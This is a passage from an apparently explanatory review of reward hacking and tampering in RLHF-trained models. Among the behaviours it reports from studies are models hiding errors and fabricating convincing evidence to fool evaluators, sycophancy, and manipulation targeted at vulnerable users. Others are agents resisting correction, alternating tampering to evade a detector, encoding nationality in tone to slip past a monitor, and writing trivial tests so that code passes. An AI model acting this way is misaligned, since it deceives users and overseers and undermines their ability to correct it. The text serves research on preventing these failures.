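Relative to a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it increases the overestimation error $\bar E^+$ and looks better (higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$). It shows overjustification if it reduces the underestimation error $\bar E^-$ but actually performs worse (lower $J$).

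As an invented example of how deceptive inflation arises, suppose a working installation is worth 4, not trying is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −2. A hidden failure is worth −4, because the user will run into it later. Half of all attempts fail. When the log is empty, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried, so the rating depends on how likely the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is.

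| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent value if the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 25% | Apparent value at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and leaves errors visible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1 | −3 |

The trusting evaluator teaches the assistant to hide errors. With these numbers, the assistant's best choice switches when the evaluator's suspicion passes 50%.

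An evaluator's suspicion can also lead the assistant to do worse work. Suppose another package always installs successfully but prints nothing unless the assistant requests a long printout that clutters the log. Installing it is worth 4 without the printout and 3 with it, and not trying is worth 0. An evaluator who thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean success or no attempt rates the installation without a printout at 2, so the assistant learns to produce the printout. The evaluator no longer underestimates the work, but the user gets a result worth 3 instead of 4. Lang and colleagues compare this overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. More trust wouldn't solve the problem, because an evaluator who takes an empty log as proof of success would give the same rating to an assistant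 that skipped the installation.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these faults appears whenever a partial view leads RLHF to the wrong policy. The proof follows from the definitions, since

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}} = J + \bar E^+ - \bar E^-.$$

A policy that is best by $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ but not by $J$ looks better than one that is best by $J$ but not by $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$, even though it is worse. Its $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ must therefore be larger, so either its $\bar E^+$ is higher (deceptive inflation) or its $\bar E^-$ is lower (overjustification).

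The result doesn't depend on what the assistant knows about the evaluator, so it doesn't require planning. It does require that the same events always produce the same log, and that evaluators' beliefs don't keep up with changes in the policy. An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how often the assistant hid errors would rate it correctly on average.

Developers could try to model what evaluators can see and correct for it. In small simulations, this led to the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. In the remaining case, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices contained no information about how much they minded the suppression. The correction also requires knowing what the evaluator believes after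 seeing each log, which was easy here only because the evaluator was simulated.

### Making wrong work look right

Evaluators can also misjudge an answer when they have all the information they need, because they lack the time or skill to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with two tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the text. In the second, a model wrote programs, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

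For programming, the training reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward after noticing that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, slightly below the correlation of 0.63 between the evaluators' own verdicts.

RLHF raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but barely changed how many were correct. The evaluators made more mistakes afterwards:

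| Task | Training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | Reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions about a text | Reward model trained on general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

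Guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time, so the evaluators were not much better than chance before RLHF, and in one case did worse than chance afterwards. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard.

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the later version did it more convincingly. When asked about open-access publishing, the later version made up a quotation full of statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. It also stopped making the self-contradictory arguments that had often exposed the earlier version's errors. In the programming task, the later model's code was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests. Wrong programs from the later model could pass all of those tests. In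 one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test its evaluator tried.

One detector of deliberate deception works by examining a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3% on a model trained to write flawed code after a trigger, but little better than chance (50%) on the RLHF-trained model. One explanation is that the RLHF-trained model had no internal record of deceiving anyone and had only learned to write code that passes easy tests.

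How far these results apply to ordinary RLHF is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the texts were cut so short in training that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models weren't given the texts at all. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly or be rewarded for it, and could only learn to be persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues trained the model themselves, it chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

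They then repaired the set-up that used general chat preferences by supplying the full texts, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 and letting it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the texts again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains why the original model didn't learn the task, but the choice of model or prompt may explain part of the decline in accuracy.

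Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the texts from the reward model to imitate evaluators with no time to check them. The second point is weak because the experiment's human evaluators had the texts, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

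Nobody has repeated the human part of the study, so its error rates still stand as measurements of those people judging those models. The criticism applies to the claim that standard training produces such models. The programming result is more robust, although the training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The repaired experiment suggests that a model learns to give correct answers when it can find them and the grader can recognise them. The original experiment shows what can happen when neither condition holds, as may be the case when developers train models on problems too hard for both the model and its evaluators.

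### Changing what the person believes or wants

A persuasive wrong answer misleads someone about one piece of work, but an assistant can also have a longer-lasting influence by changing the standard a person uses to judge later answers. For example, a user might come to share the assistant's opinions, depend on its reassurance or enjoy what it is good at providing.

The best-documented form is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches their views. People and reward models also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Training on such choices will produce some sycophancy even if no rater wants it.

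OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had begun to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

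OpenAI had only weak warning signs before it released the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The user trial couldn't have shown whether the model was sycophantic, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and a sycophantic model would also do well on that measure. OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the model planned to please anyone. The account is the company's own explanation after the event, and it isn't backed by a published experiment that removes only the thumbs-up reward.

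A model can also learn to manipulate only the users who are vulnerable to it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users in settings like therapy-style conversations and travel booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them from the conversation, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

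Developers could easily miss such behaviour. If 2% of conversations are bad, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none, and a test that includes only users who aren't vulnerable would never reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues tried further safety training and used another model to filter out bad responses. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target a vulnerable minority if its members are recognisable from what they write. But a language model played the users, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people are vulnerable or how easy they are to recognise.

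### Whose preferences count after they change

If an assistant changes what a person wants, the person's later satisfaction is poor evidence that the change was good. Suppose the assistant imagined by Kumar and colleagues could get a keen reader hooked on a game, with these invented ratings:

| What the assistant does | Rating by the person's original preferences | Rating by the preferences they would have after getting hooked |
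|---|---|---|
| Leaves their tastes alone | 6 | 3 |
| Gets them hooked on the game | 2 | 9 |

The reader would rather stay a reader, but is glad of the change after becoming a player. An assistant trained on the ratings it actually receives gets a 6 if the person stays a reader and a 9 if they become a player, so it learns to get people hooked.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that methods which assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward this kind of influence. One response is always to judge by the original preferences. This protects the reader, but it would also penalise an assistant for helping someone come to enjoy a language they had found tedious. Judging by the final preferences means approving any change that succeeds. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences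 change, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Making the system optimise over a shorter period helps somewhat because slow changes then bring it less reward, but quick ones can still increase its reward.

Uninfluenceable learning, in which the agent's actions can't affect what it learns about the user's goals, would remove the incentive to change the ratings. Designers would still have to choose which preferences the agent should learn.

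Another approach is to judge how a change came about. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that a person can scrutinise, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. Someone who takes up a language after hearing honest reasons has authorised the change in a way that someone frightened into it has not. With this approach, evaluators don't have to choose between the earlier and later self, and they have something to look for in a conversation. But it handles the game badly, because exposure can change tastes without any argument. In that case it seems sensible to give the earlier preferences extra weight when the system benefits from the change, while letting people revise them deliberately. Measuring satisfaction can't settle this, because it is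 a judgement about who should bear the risk of error.

### Shaping the data from which preferences are learned

An assistant can also affect its future training without misleading anyone. Evaluators compare the answers it writes, so if a habit tends to appear in the better answers, they will tend to choose answers with that habit. Hahm and colleagues call this alignment tampering and demonstrate it with a harmless habit, unnecessary use of the word "AI".

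Hahm and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on two kinds of answer to requests containing the phrase "can you". One kind was accurate and safe but kept mentioning AI, while the other avoided the word "AI" but was unhelpful and told the user to do harmful things. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's answers to each of 5,120 requests, and the researchers used the best and worst as a training pair. In 41.21% of pairs, the higher-ranked answer mentioned AI and the lower-ranked one didn't. The reverse happened in only 0.12%.

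When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content, it preferred the version without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But a reward model trained on its rankings preferred the version with the word in 76.9% of matched pairs, because it had learned to associate the word with higher-ranked answers. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 100%. Only about a fifth of requests in the underlying dataset contain "can you", the phrase that first triggered the habit, so the habit must have spread well beyond those requests.

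Human raters also tended to prefer answers that mentioned AI. Twenty people picked the best and worst of four answers to each of about 1,000 requests. In 36.05% of cases, the best answer mentioned AI and the worst didn't, while the reverse happened in 1.31%.

An obvious remedy is a reward model that was not trained on the skewed comparisons. Hahm and colleagues tried four, all of which gave higher scores to answers that didn't mention AI when the content was otherwise similar. In best-of-n sampling, the share of answers mentioning AI still rose as $n$ increased. Suppose a reward model gives 10 points for a helpful answer and takes off 1 for mentioning AI needlessly. A helpful answer that mentions AI scores 9, and a harmful one that doesn't scores 0. A helpful answer that doesn't mention AI would score 10, but this assistant hardly ever writes one. The reward model can only choose among the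 answers it receives, so it usually picks a helpful one that mentions AI. Hahm and colleagues tested these external reward models only by sampling. Reinforcement learning can change what the assistant writes, so it might eventually produce helpful answers that don't mention AI.

Further experiments tested the two routes separately. When answers with and without the word were about equally good, sampling more of them didn't increase its use. When answers with the word were slightly better, its use rose from 11.0% to 33.2% as $n$ went from 1 to 16. Hahm and colleagues also trained two ordinary models, in which the word had no link to quality, against reward models that had learned from the skewed comparisons. Use of the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Skewed data can therefore pass on a habit by itself, but the effect was much smaller.

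The same procedure amplified promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, sexist propaganda, and statements in which the AI argued against being switched off. Among existing remedies, two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features kept the use of "AI" below 70% but limited the improvement in quality. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons slowed the growth in the term's use by the fifth round, but quality also improved more slowly.

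Hahm and colleagues planted the link between the word and quality, and they say they don't know whether such links arise in normal training. Their link was extreme, because answers that didn't mention AI usually gave bad advice. Milder links seem likely, because a model's good answers will share some habits of style or opinion. The experiment shows that RLHF can amplify an existing link even when the model has no information that it is in training. Planning would matter if a model created the link on purpose, as in the earlier example of an assistant that polishes only the answers that use its favourite software library.

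### Competing for audiences, real and simulated

Companies and campaigns can also train models on what sells or wins votes, as well as on raters' judgments. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two 8-billion-parameter models. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and 20 fictional people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou prompted the models to stay truthful.

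After training, the share of one model's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, an increase of 188.6%, while its success against the untrained version rose to 7.5 points above an even split. One post reported 80 deaths in a bombing for which the source listed at least 78. The other model's disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training. Misleading claims in its sales pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a change small enough to be noise, since three checks of the untrained model's pitches had found rates between 1.76% and 2.54%.

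El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims increased again on average, but election disinformation didn't, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The results support the idea that competing for approval can make messages less honest, but they depend on who is in the audience and don't establish a general rate.

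El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Training with simulated customers therefore made the pitches more persuasive to real people too. Lies can't explain much of the gain, since few pitches contained misleading claims before or after training. The test didn't show whether training on real customers' feedback would also lead to dishonesty. El and Zou note that real users can use outside knowledge to penalise made-up claims, whereas a simulated customer may believe that a watch case is made of silicone because the pitch says so.

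Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured influence on people directly, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, or read one-sided information cards. The model always had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one condition, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, they didn't mention these techniques and told it not to deceive.

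In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. The lower figure shows that a model can resort to manipulation without being told to, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, where the model has no hidden goal.

More manipulation often didn't mean more influence. On policy, the model changed beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the versions with and without manipulative instructions. The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health. On health, participants who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their beliefs than those who read the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour, while disparaging other groups was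 associated with more change in beliefs. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear with people who were already resisting.

A developer who only counts manipulative phrases could therefore miss the most effective influence. But measuring only changes of mind doesn't distinguish manipulation from good arguments, so Akbulut and colleagues measure both the phrases and the changes of mind.

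They also generated artificial conversations, in which the model used manipulative techniques more often than it did with real participants. They suggest that simulated people interact differently, so a rate measured on simulated users may not hold for real ones. Results from real people in one country may not hold in another either, since participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

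None of these studies trained a model on real people's reactions and then watched it harm them, which would be the most direct test. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. Researchers can still train models on real ratings in low-stakes tasks, but evidence about serious harm must come largely from products already in use, as it did with GPT-4o.

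## Designing agents that gain nothing by tampering

Developers can protect the scoring process by encrypting it or isolating it from the agent. Everitt and colleagues don't expect these barriers to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them. They therefore look for objectives that give the agent no reason to tamper, however capable it becomes.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

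Their graph of causes and effects is called a causal influence diagram. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, and diamond-shaped utility nodes stand for the quantities whose expected total the agent maximises. Round chance nodes stand for everything else, such as the state of the world or the reward function in force. A solid arrow means one node may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses.

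Such a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove one. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its utility. But an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. For example, if a reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent has nothing to gain by changing it, even though it lies on such a path.

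If a quantity affects an agent's utility only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can benefit from influencing that quantity only by making it more informative. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a fitness tracker. The system has a direct incentive to change the user's physical activity, but its only incentive to influence the step count or the tracker's firmware is to get better information.

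These conclusions depend on drawing the causal diagram's arrows correctly. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that imply the same probabilities whatever policy the agent follows, although only one diagram in each pair identifies the incentives correctly. Designers therefore need a model that gets the causes right as well as predicting accurately.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

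In the rocks-and-diamonds grid world, a path runs from the agent's actions through the reward parameters to its later rewards. At step $k$, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at that time and $m$ is the last step. It can raise this total by improving the state or by changing the function, which is why it sets both parameters to $+1$ and collects everything.

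The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem in 2007 while designing agents that could rewrite all of their own code. His solution was to make the agent judge every future by the reward function it has now:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Only a subscript has changed, but the agent can no longer raise the total by later replacing its reward function with one that gives higher rewards. Everitt and colleagues call this approach current-reward-function optimisation.

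Future reward functions can still matter indirectly, because they will guide the agent's later actions. Suppose the agent starts with the reversed parameters, which reward rocks and penalise diamonds. The table compares the reward the agent expects per step once the objects are in place, measured by that starting function.

| What happens to the parameters | What its later selves bring in | Value if the agent plans for its later selves | Value if it ignores the change |
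|---|---|---|---|
| They stay as they are | Both rocks | 2 | 2 |
| The user corrects them | The diamond | −1 | 2 |
| The agent flips the diamond parameter | Everything | 1 | 2 |

An agent that plans for its later selves does best by protecting its current reward function, so it avoids both the user and the parameter tiles and gathers rocks. It gains nothing by inflating its reward, but it resists correction.

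The other agent chooses as if it would pursue its present goal forever, so it expects to collect two rocks whatever happens to the parameters. It has no reason to step on the parameter tiles or to walk around the user in its path. It sets off for the rocks, the user corrects it as it passes, and it gathers diamonds from then on. Everitt and colleagues take this idea from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt.

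Indifference to correction also means the agent won't seek it. If the user stood a few tiles off the direct route, this agent would have no reason to make the detour. It can also waste effort, for instance by filling the goal area with rocks that it then has to clear out. Designers who expect to revise the reward function need this indifferent agent, but those who mainly fear accidental damage to the function might prefer the agent that protects it.

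Both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can read the function, since the agent might then rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also reward states of the world, not its own future contents. If it gave extra reward each time it was updated, the agent would have a reason to seek updates.

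The agent that plans for its later selves needs the further assumption that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function just to learn something from the user's reaction. The agent that ignores changes to the function avoids this problem if it also assumes that its later selves won't see those changes.

### Learning a goal without influencing it

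An agent that ignores future corrections can't prepare for them, but an agent with uninfluenceable learning can.

In direct learning, the agent maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ is the reward function the user intends. The agent never observes $\Theta_*$ but estimates it by Bayes' rule, using the user's corrections as evidence. Falsifying the evidence wouldn't change what the user wants, so the agent gains nothing by it. In the grid world, an agent that knows it can trust the user's correction visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

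The weak point is the rule for inferring what users want from the evidence. The agent never sees the true reward, so it can't learn this rule from experience, and designers have to supply it. If they assumed that late-night corrections are usually mistakes, the agent would ignore a genuine one. Designers often assume that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of their goals, but this doesn't describe corrections that the agent has corrupted.

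With the counterfactual design, the designer does not have to specify that rule. The agent maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t)$, where $\tilde\Theta_t$ is the reward function that would have been in force if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy from the start. Nothing the agent does now can change what would have happened under that policy. Suppose the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that its reward function would have favoured diamonds under that policy, so it gathers diamonds.

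For the same reason, the agent may ignore a correction that its own behaviour provoked. Suppose a gardening robot tramples a flower bed and its owner adds a penalty for trampling. The robot may disregard the penalty, because under the safe policy it would have stood still and the owner would never have thought to add one.

Both kinds of learning leave the agent with an incentive to gather information, which it can do in harmful ways, such as Everitt and colleagues' example of forcefully interrogating its user. They suggest making the agent ignore possible changes to the learning process, just as the diamond-gathering agent ignored changes to its reward function. If the learning caused trouble, the user could then replace it with a process that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

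### Rewarding what the agent believes

None of these designs deals with the fake diamonds taped to the camera, which leave the reward function itself intact.

Everitt and colleagues build on Hibbard's proposal to define utility over the agent's model of the world. An agent that plans ahead often summarises what it has seen in a belief state $B_t$, such as a list of probabilities for where the diamonds are. A belief-based reward function $R(B_t;\Theta)$ scores this belief state instead of the camera image, so the agent gets no reward for a picture it knows is fake.

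This requires the agent to keep track of the real diamonds. In the grid world, the agent's view starts out clear and can become clear again, because adding a fifth fake diamond removes all the fakes. An agent trained to predict its future observations therefore needs to remember what is behind the fakes. If no future observation could reveal the difference between real and fake diamonds, this training might not teach the agent to distinguish them.

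The reward function also has to match the way the agent's model encodes its beliefs. One version of the model might record 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained version records it as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then favour the opposite behaviour. Designers can remove the incentive to exploit this by making the agent ignore future changes to its model, but they must still update the reward function whenever the encoding changes.

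A reward function could instead depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. In the grid world, it could give a reward only if the agent takes one step up, moves right and then stops. But designers who know the right steps in that much detail might as well program them directly.

### Decoupled approval

The argument so far assumes an ideal agent that maximises exactly what its designers wrote down. A trained agent's behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two versions of an algorithm receive feedback from the same function, yet one learns to tamper and the other doesn't. The paper therefore analyses how each training update changes the agent's behaviour.

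The method replaces reward with approval, which is a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. The agent therefore needs to maximise only its immediate approval. At each step, it draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to judge the other, and it trains only on that judgement.

Suppose an agent works half the time and tampers the other half. Working deserves an approval of 1, while tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next feedback the agent receives.

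| Action under evaluation | Feedback if the agent has just taken this action | Average feedback if it draws the two actions separately |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 10 | 5 |

With separate draws, half of the answers about each action gain the extra 10, so both averages rise by 5 and work keeps its true lead of 1. More generally, Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering turns a judgement $d$ into $d + c_s$, where the distortion $c_s$ depends on the state but not on the question. They prove that the distortion then cancels out of the expected update for policy gradient methods.

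The test took place in the REALab simulator, where an agent can corrupt its feedback by pushing either of two blocks. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor that unlocked a room with a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
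| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward the agent can't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate at which agents disturb them by accident. Most of the improvement came from approval alone. Agents trained on approval of the actions they took didn't go looking for the blocks, but they tampered when their route to the apples passed near them. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. These figures are averages over two training runs.

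The detector caught all the tampering when the researchers tested it on a separate, ordinary agent. But the agent trained against the detector learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval needs a supervisor who can foresee the consequences of actions, including those the agent never takes. The experiment used a simulated supervisor, a network trained on the true reward. Training the agent took about 100 million steps, so people couldn't have answered every request for approval.

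The method's main assumption fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback specifically for themselves. The assistant that gets its user hooked on games is probably taking such an action, because the user comes to approve of suggesting games and not of everything the assistant might do. If tampering in the example above added 10 only to answers about tampering, its average feedback would be 5, compared with 1 for work. If the agent tampered only 5% of the time, the average for tampering would be 0.5, so training would still favour work. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the rarity of such actions may protect the method in practice, but they haven't proved it.

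### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use the same short-sightedness against reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action prepares the ground for a later one. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action also gets credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's approval, $r^A$, which estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task:

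$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward. In the causal influence diagram, no path runs from the present action through later states to anything used to train that action, so the agent has no incentive to set up a later hack, even one the overseer would never notice.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The rating counted for a tenth as much as passing the tests, so an agent rewarded for both had a strong reason to write easy tests. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was doing so. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times using a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged.

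MONA and the method it was compared with used the same rewards, but under MONA the model earned credit for writing tests only from the rating those tests received. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and finances did so 70% of the time, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

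The approval must come from a prediction, not from what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried having a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The hidden signals came back, because the model learned which tone would sway the frozen copy. A prediction market might have the same weakness, since traders could spot the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without saying that anything was wrong.

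The third test was Camera Dropbox, a grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Using the original project's released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked in 91.5% of cases, while those trained with MONA never hacked and did the job as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a policy that always hacked, and training stopped the hacking.

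That success relied on ideal approval, calculated from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run showed no hacking, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that usually fails has few chances to hack. The result shows how much MONA's usefulness depends on its overseer, but gives little evidence about whether learned approval would stay safe over longer training.

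MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. Once the tests exist, the model can still write code that recognises them and returns stored answers. Because it is now rewarded for approval, it can also flatter the overseer or make a bad action look promising. Smaller steps help if they are easier to judge. Longer hacks may still occur under MONA, since an agent may stumble into one whose first step happens to earn approval, or bring the habit from other training.

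The agent performs worse because it is limited to plans whose value the overseer can see in advance. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that an agent trained with MONA could have learned that move. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough. They presented it as preparation for systems whose plans people can't follow.

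### When the reward function is wrong

According to *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), tampering calls for systems that can't control their own reward signal, while present-day reward hacking calls for rewards that describe the task better. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs still leave open "the problem of specifying a good reward function". The boat in CoastRunners never tampered with its score. An agent that judged future outcomes by its current reward function and accepted every correction would still circle the lagoon until someone noticed that the points rewarded the wrong behaviour.

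## Continuous red-teaming of a system and its grader

Developers can correct a bad reward function only after someone notices the problem. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system or its grader fails, meant to find flaws before the system learns to exploit them during training or users run into them.

The system and the grader need separate tests. A red team tests the coding assistant by giving it requests and looking for bad behaviour, such as returning stored answers. It tests the grader by writing bad answers itself and checking whether any of them score well. An assistant that has never returned stored answers would pass the first test, but the second would still show that the test program gives such answers full marks, which later training could lead the assistant to exploit.

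*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al.) points out that an agent can look for ways to exploit its reward function, while the function cannot respond. The paper suggests making the reward function an agent too, so that it could look for situations that the system rates highly but a person would rate poorly. This checker would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks. That is hard to achieve when a developer is testing its own best model, but testers have some advantages. They can spend far longer on a case than the model did, search its training data, and set tasks whose answers they already know.

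### Why testing has to continue

Test results for a grader apply only to the kinds of answer the testers tried, and every training update changes which answers the system writes. Suppose one in a million of the system's answers contains a trick that fools the grader. A test on 10,000 answers has about a 1% chance of including one. If training rewards the trick until one answer in a thousand contains it, a test of the same size will include ten on average. The KL divergence between the system before and after this training is barely above zero, so developers can't use it to decide when to test again.

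Repairs also require new tests, because a reward model retrained on new comparisons may have new errors. The assistant will then train on rewards that reflect those errors.

An AI's behaviour can change even when its parameters stay the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested AI agents that could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated, about the same as with an empty record. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had seen one cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

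The instruction about visible tests may have encouraged cheating, so 33% is not a typical rate. But the comparisons show that tests of single agents can badly understate how often the same agents will cheat in a group.

### The steps of a red-teaming cycle

A full cycle has six steps:

1. State the threat: which failure the testers are looking for, and what the system can see and change.
2. Generate cases that might produce the failure.
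3. Find out what really happened, without relying on the grader.
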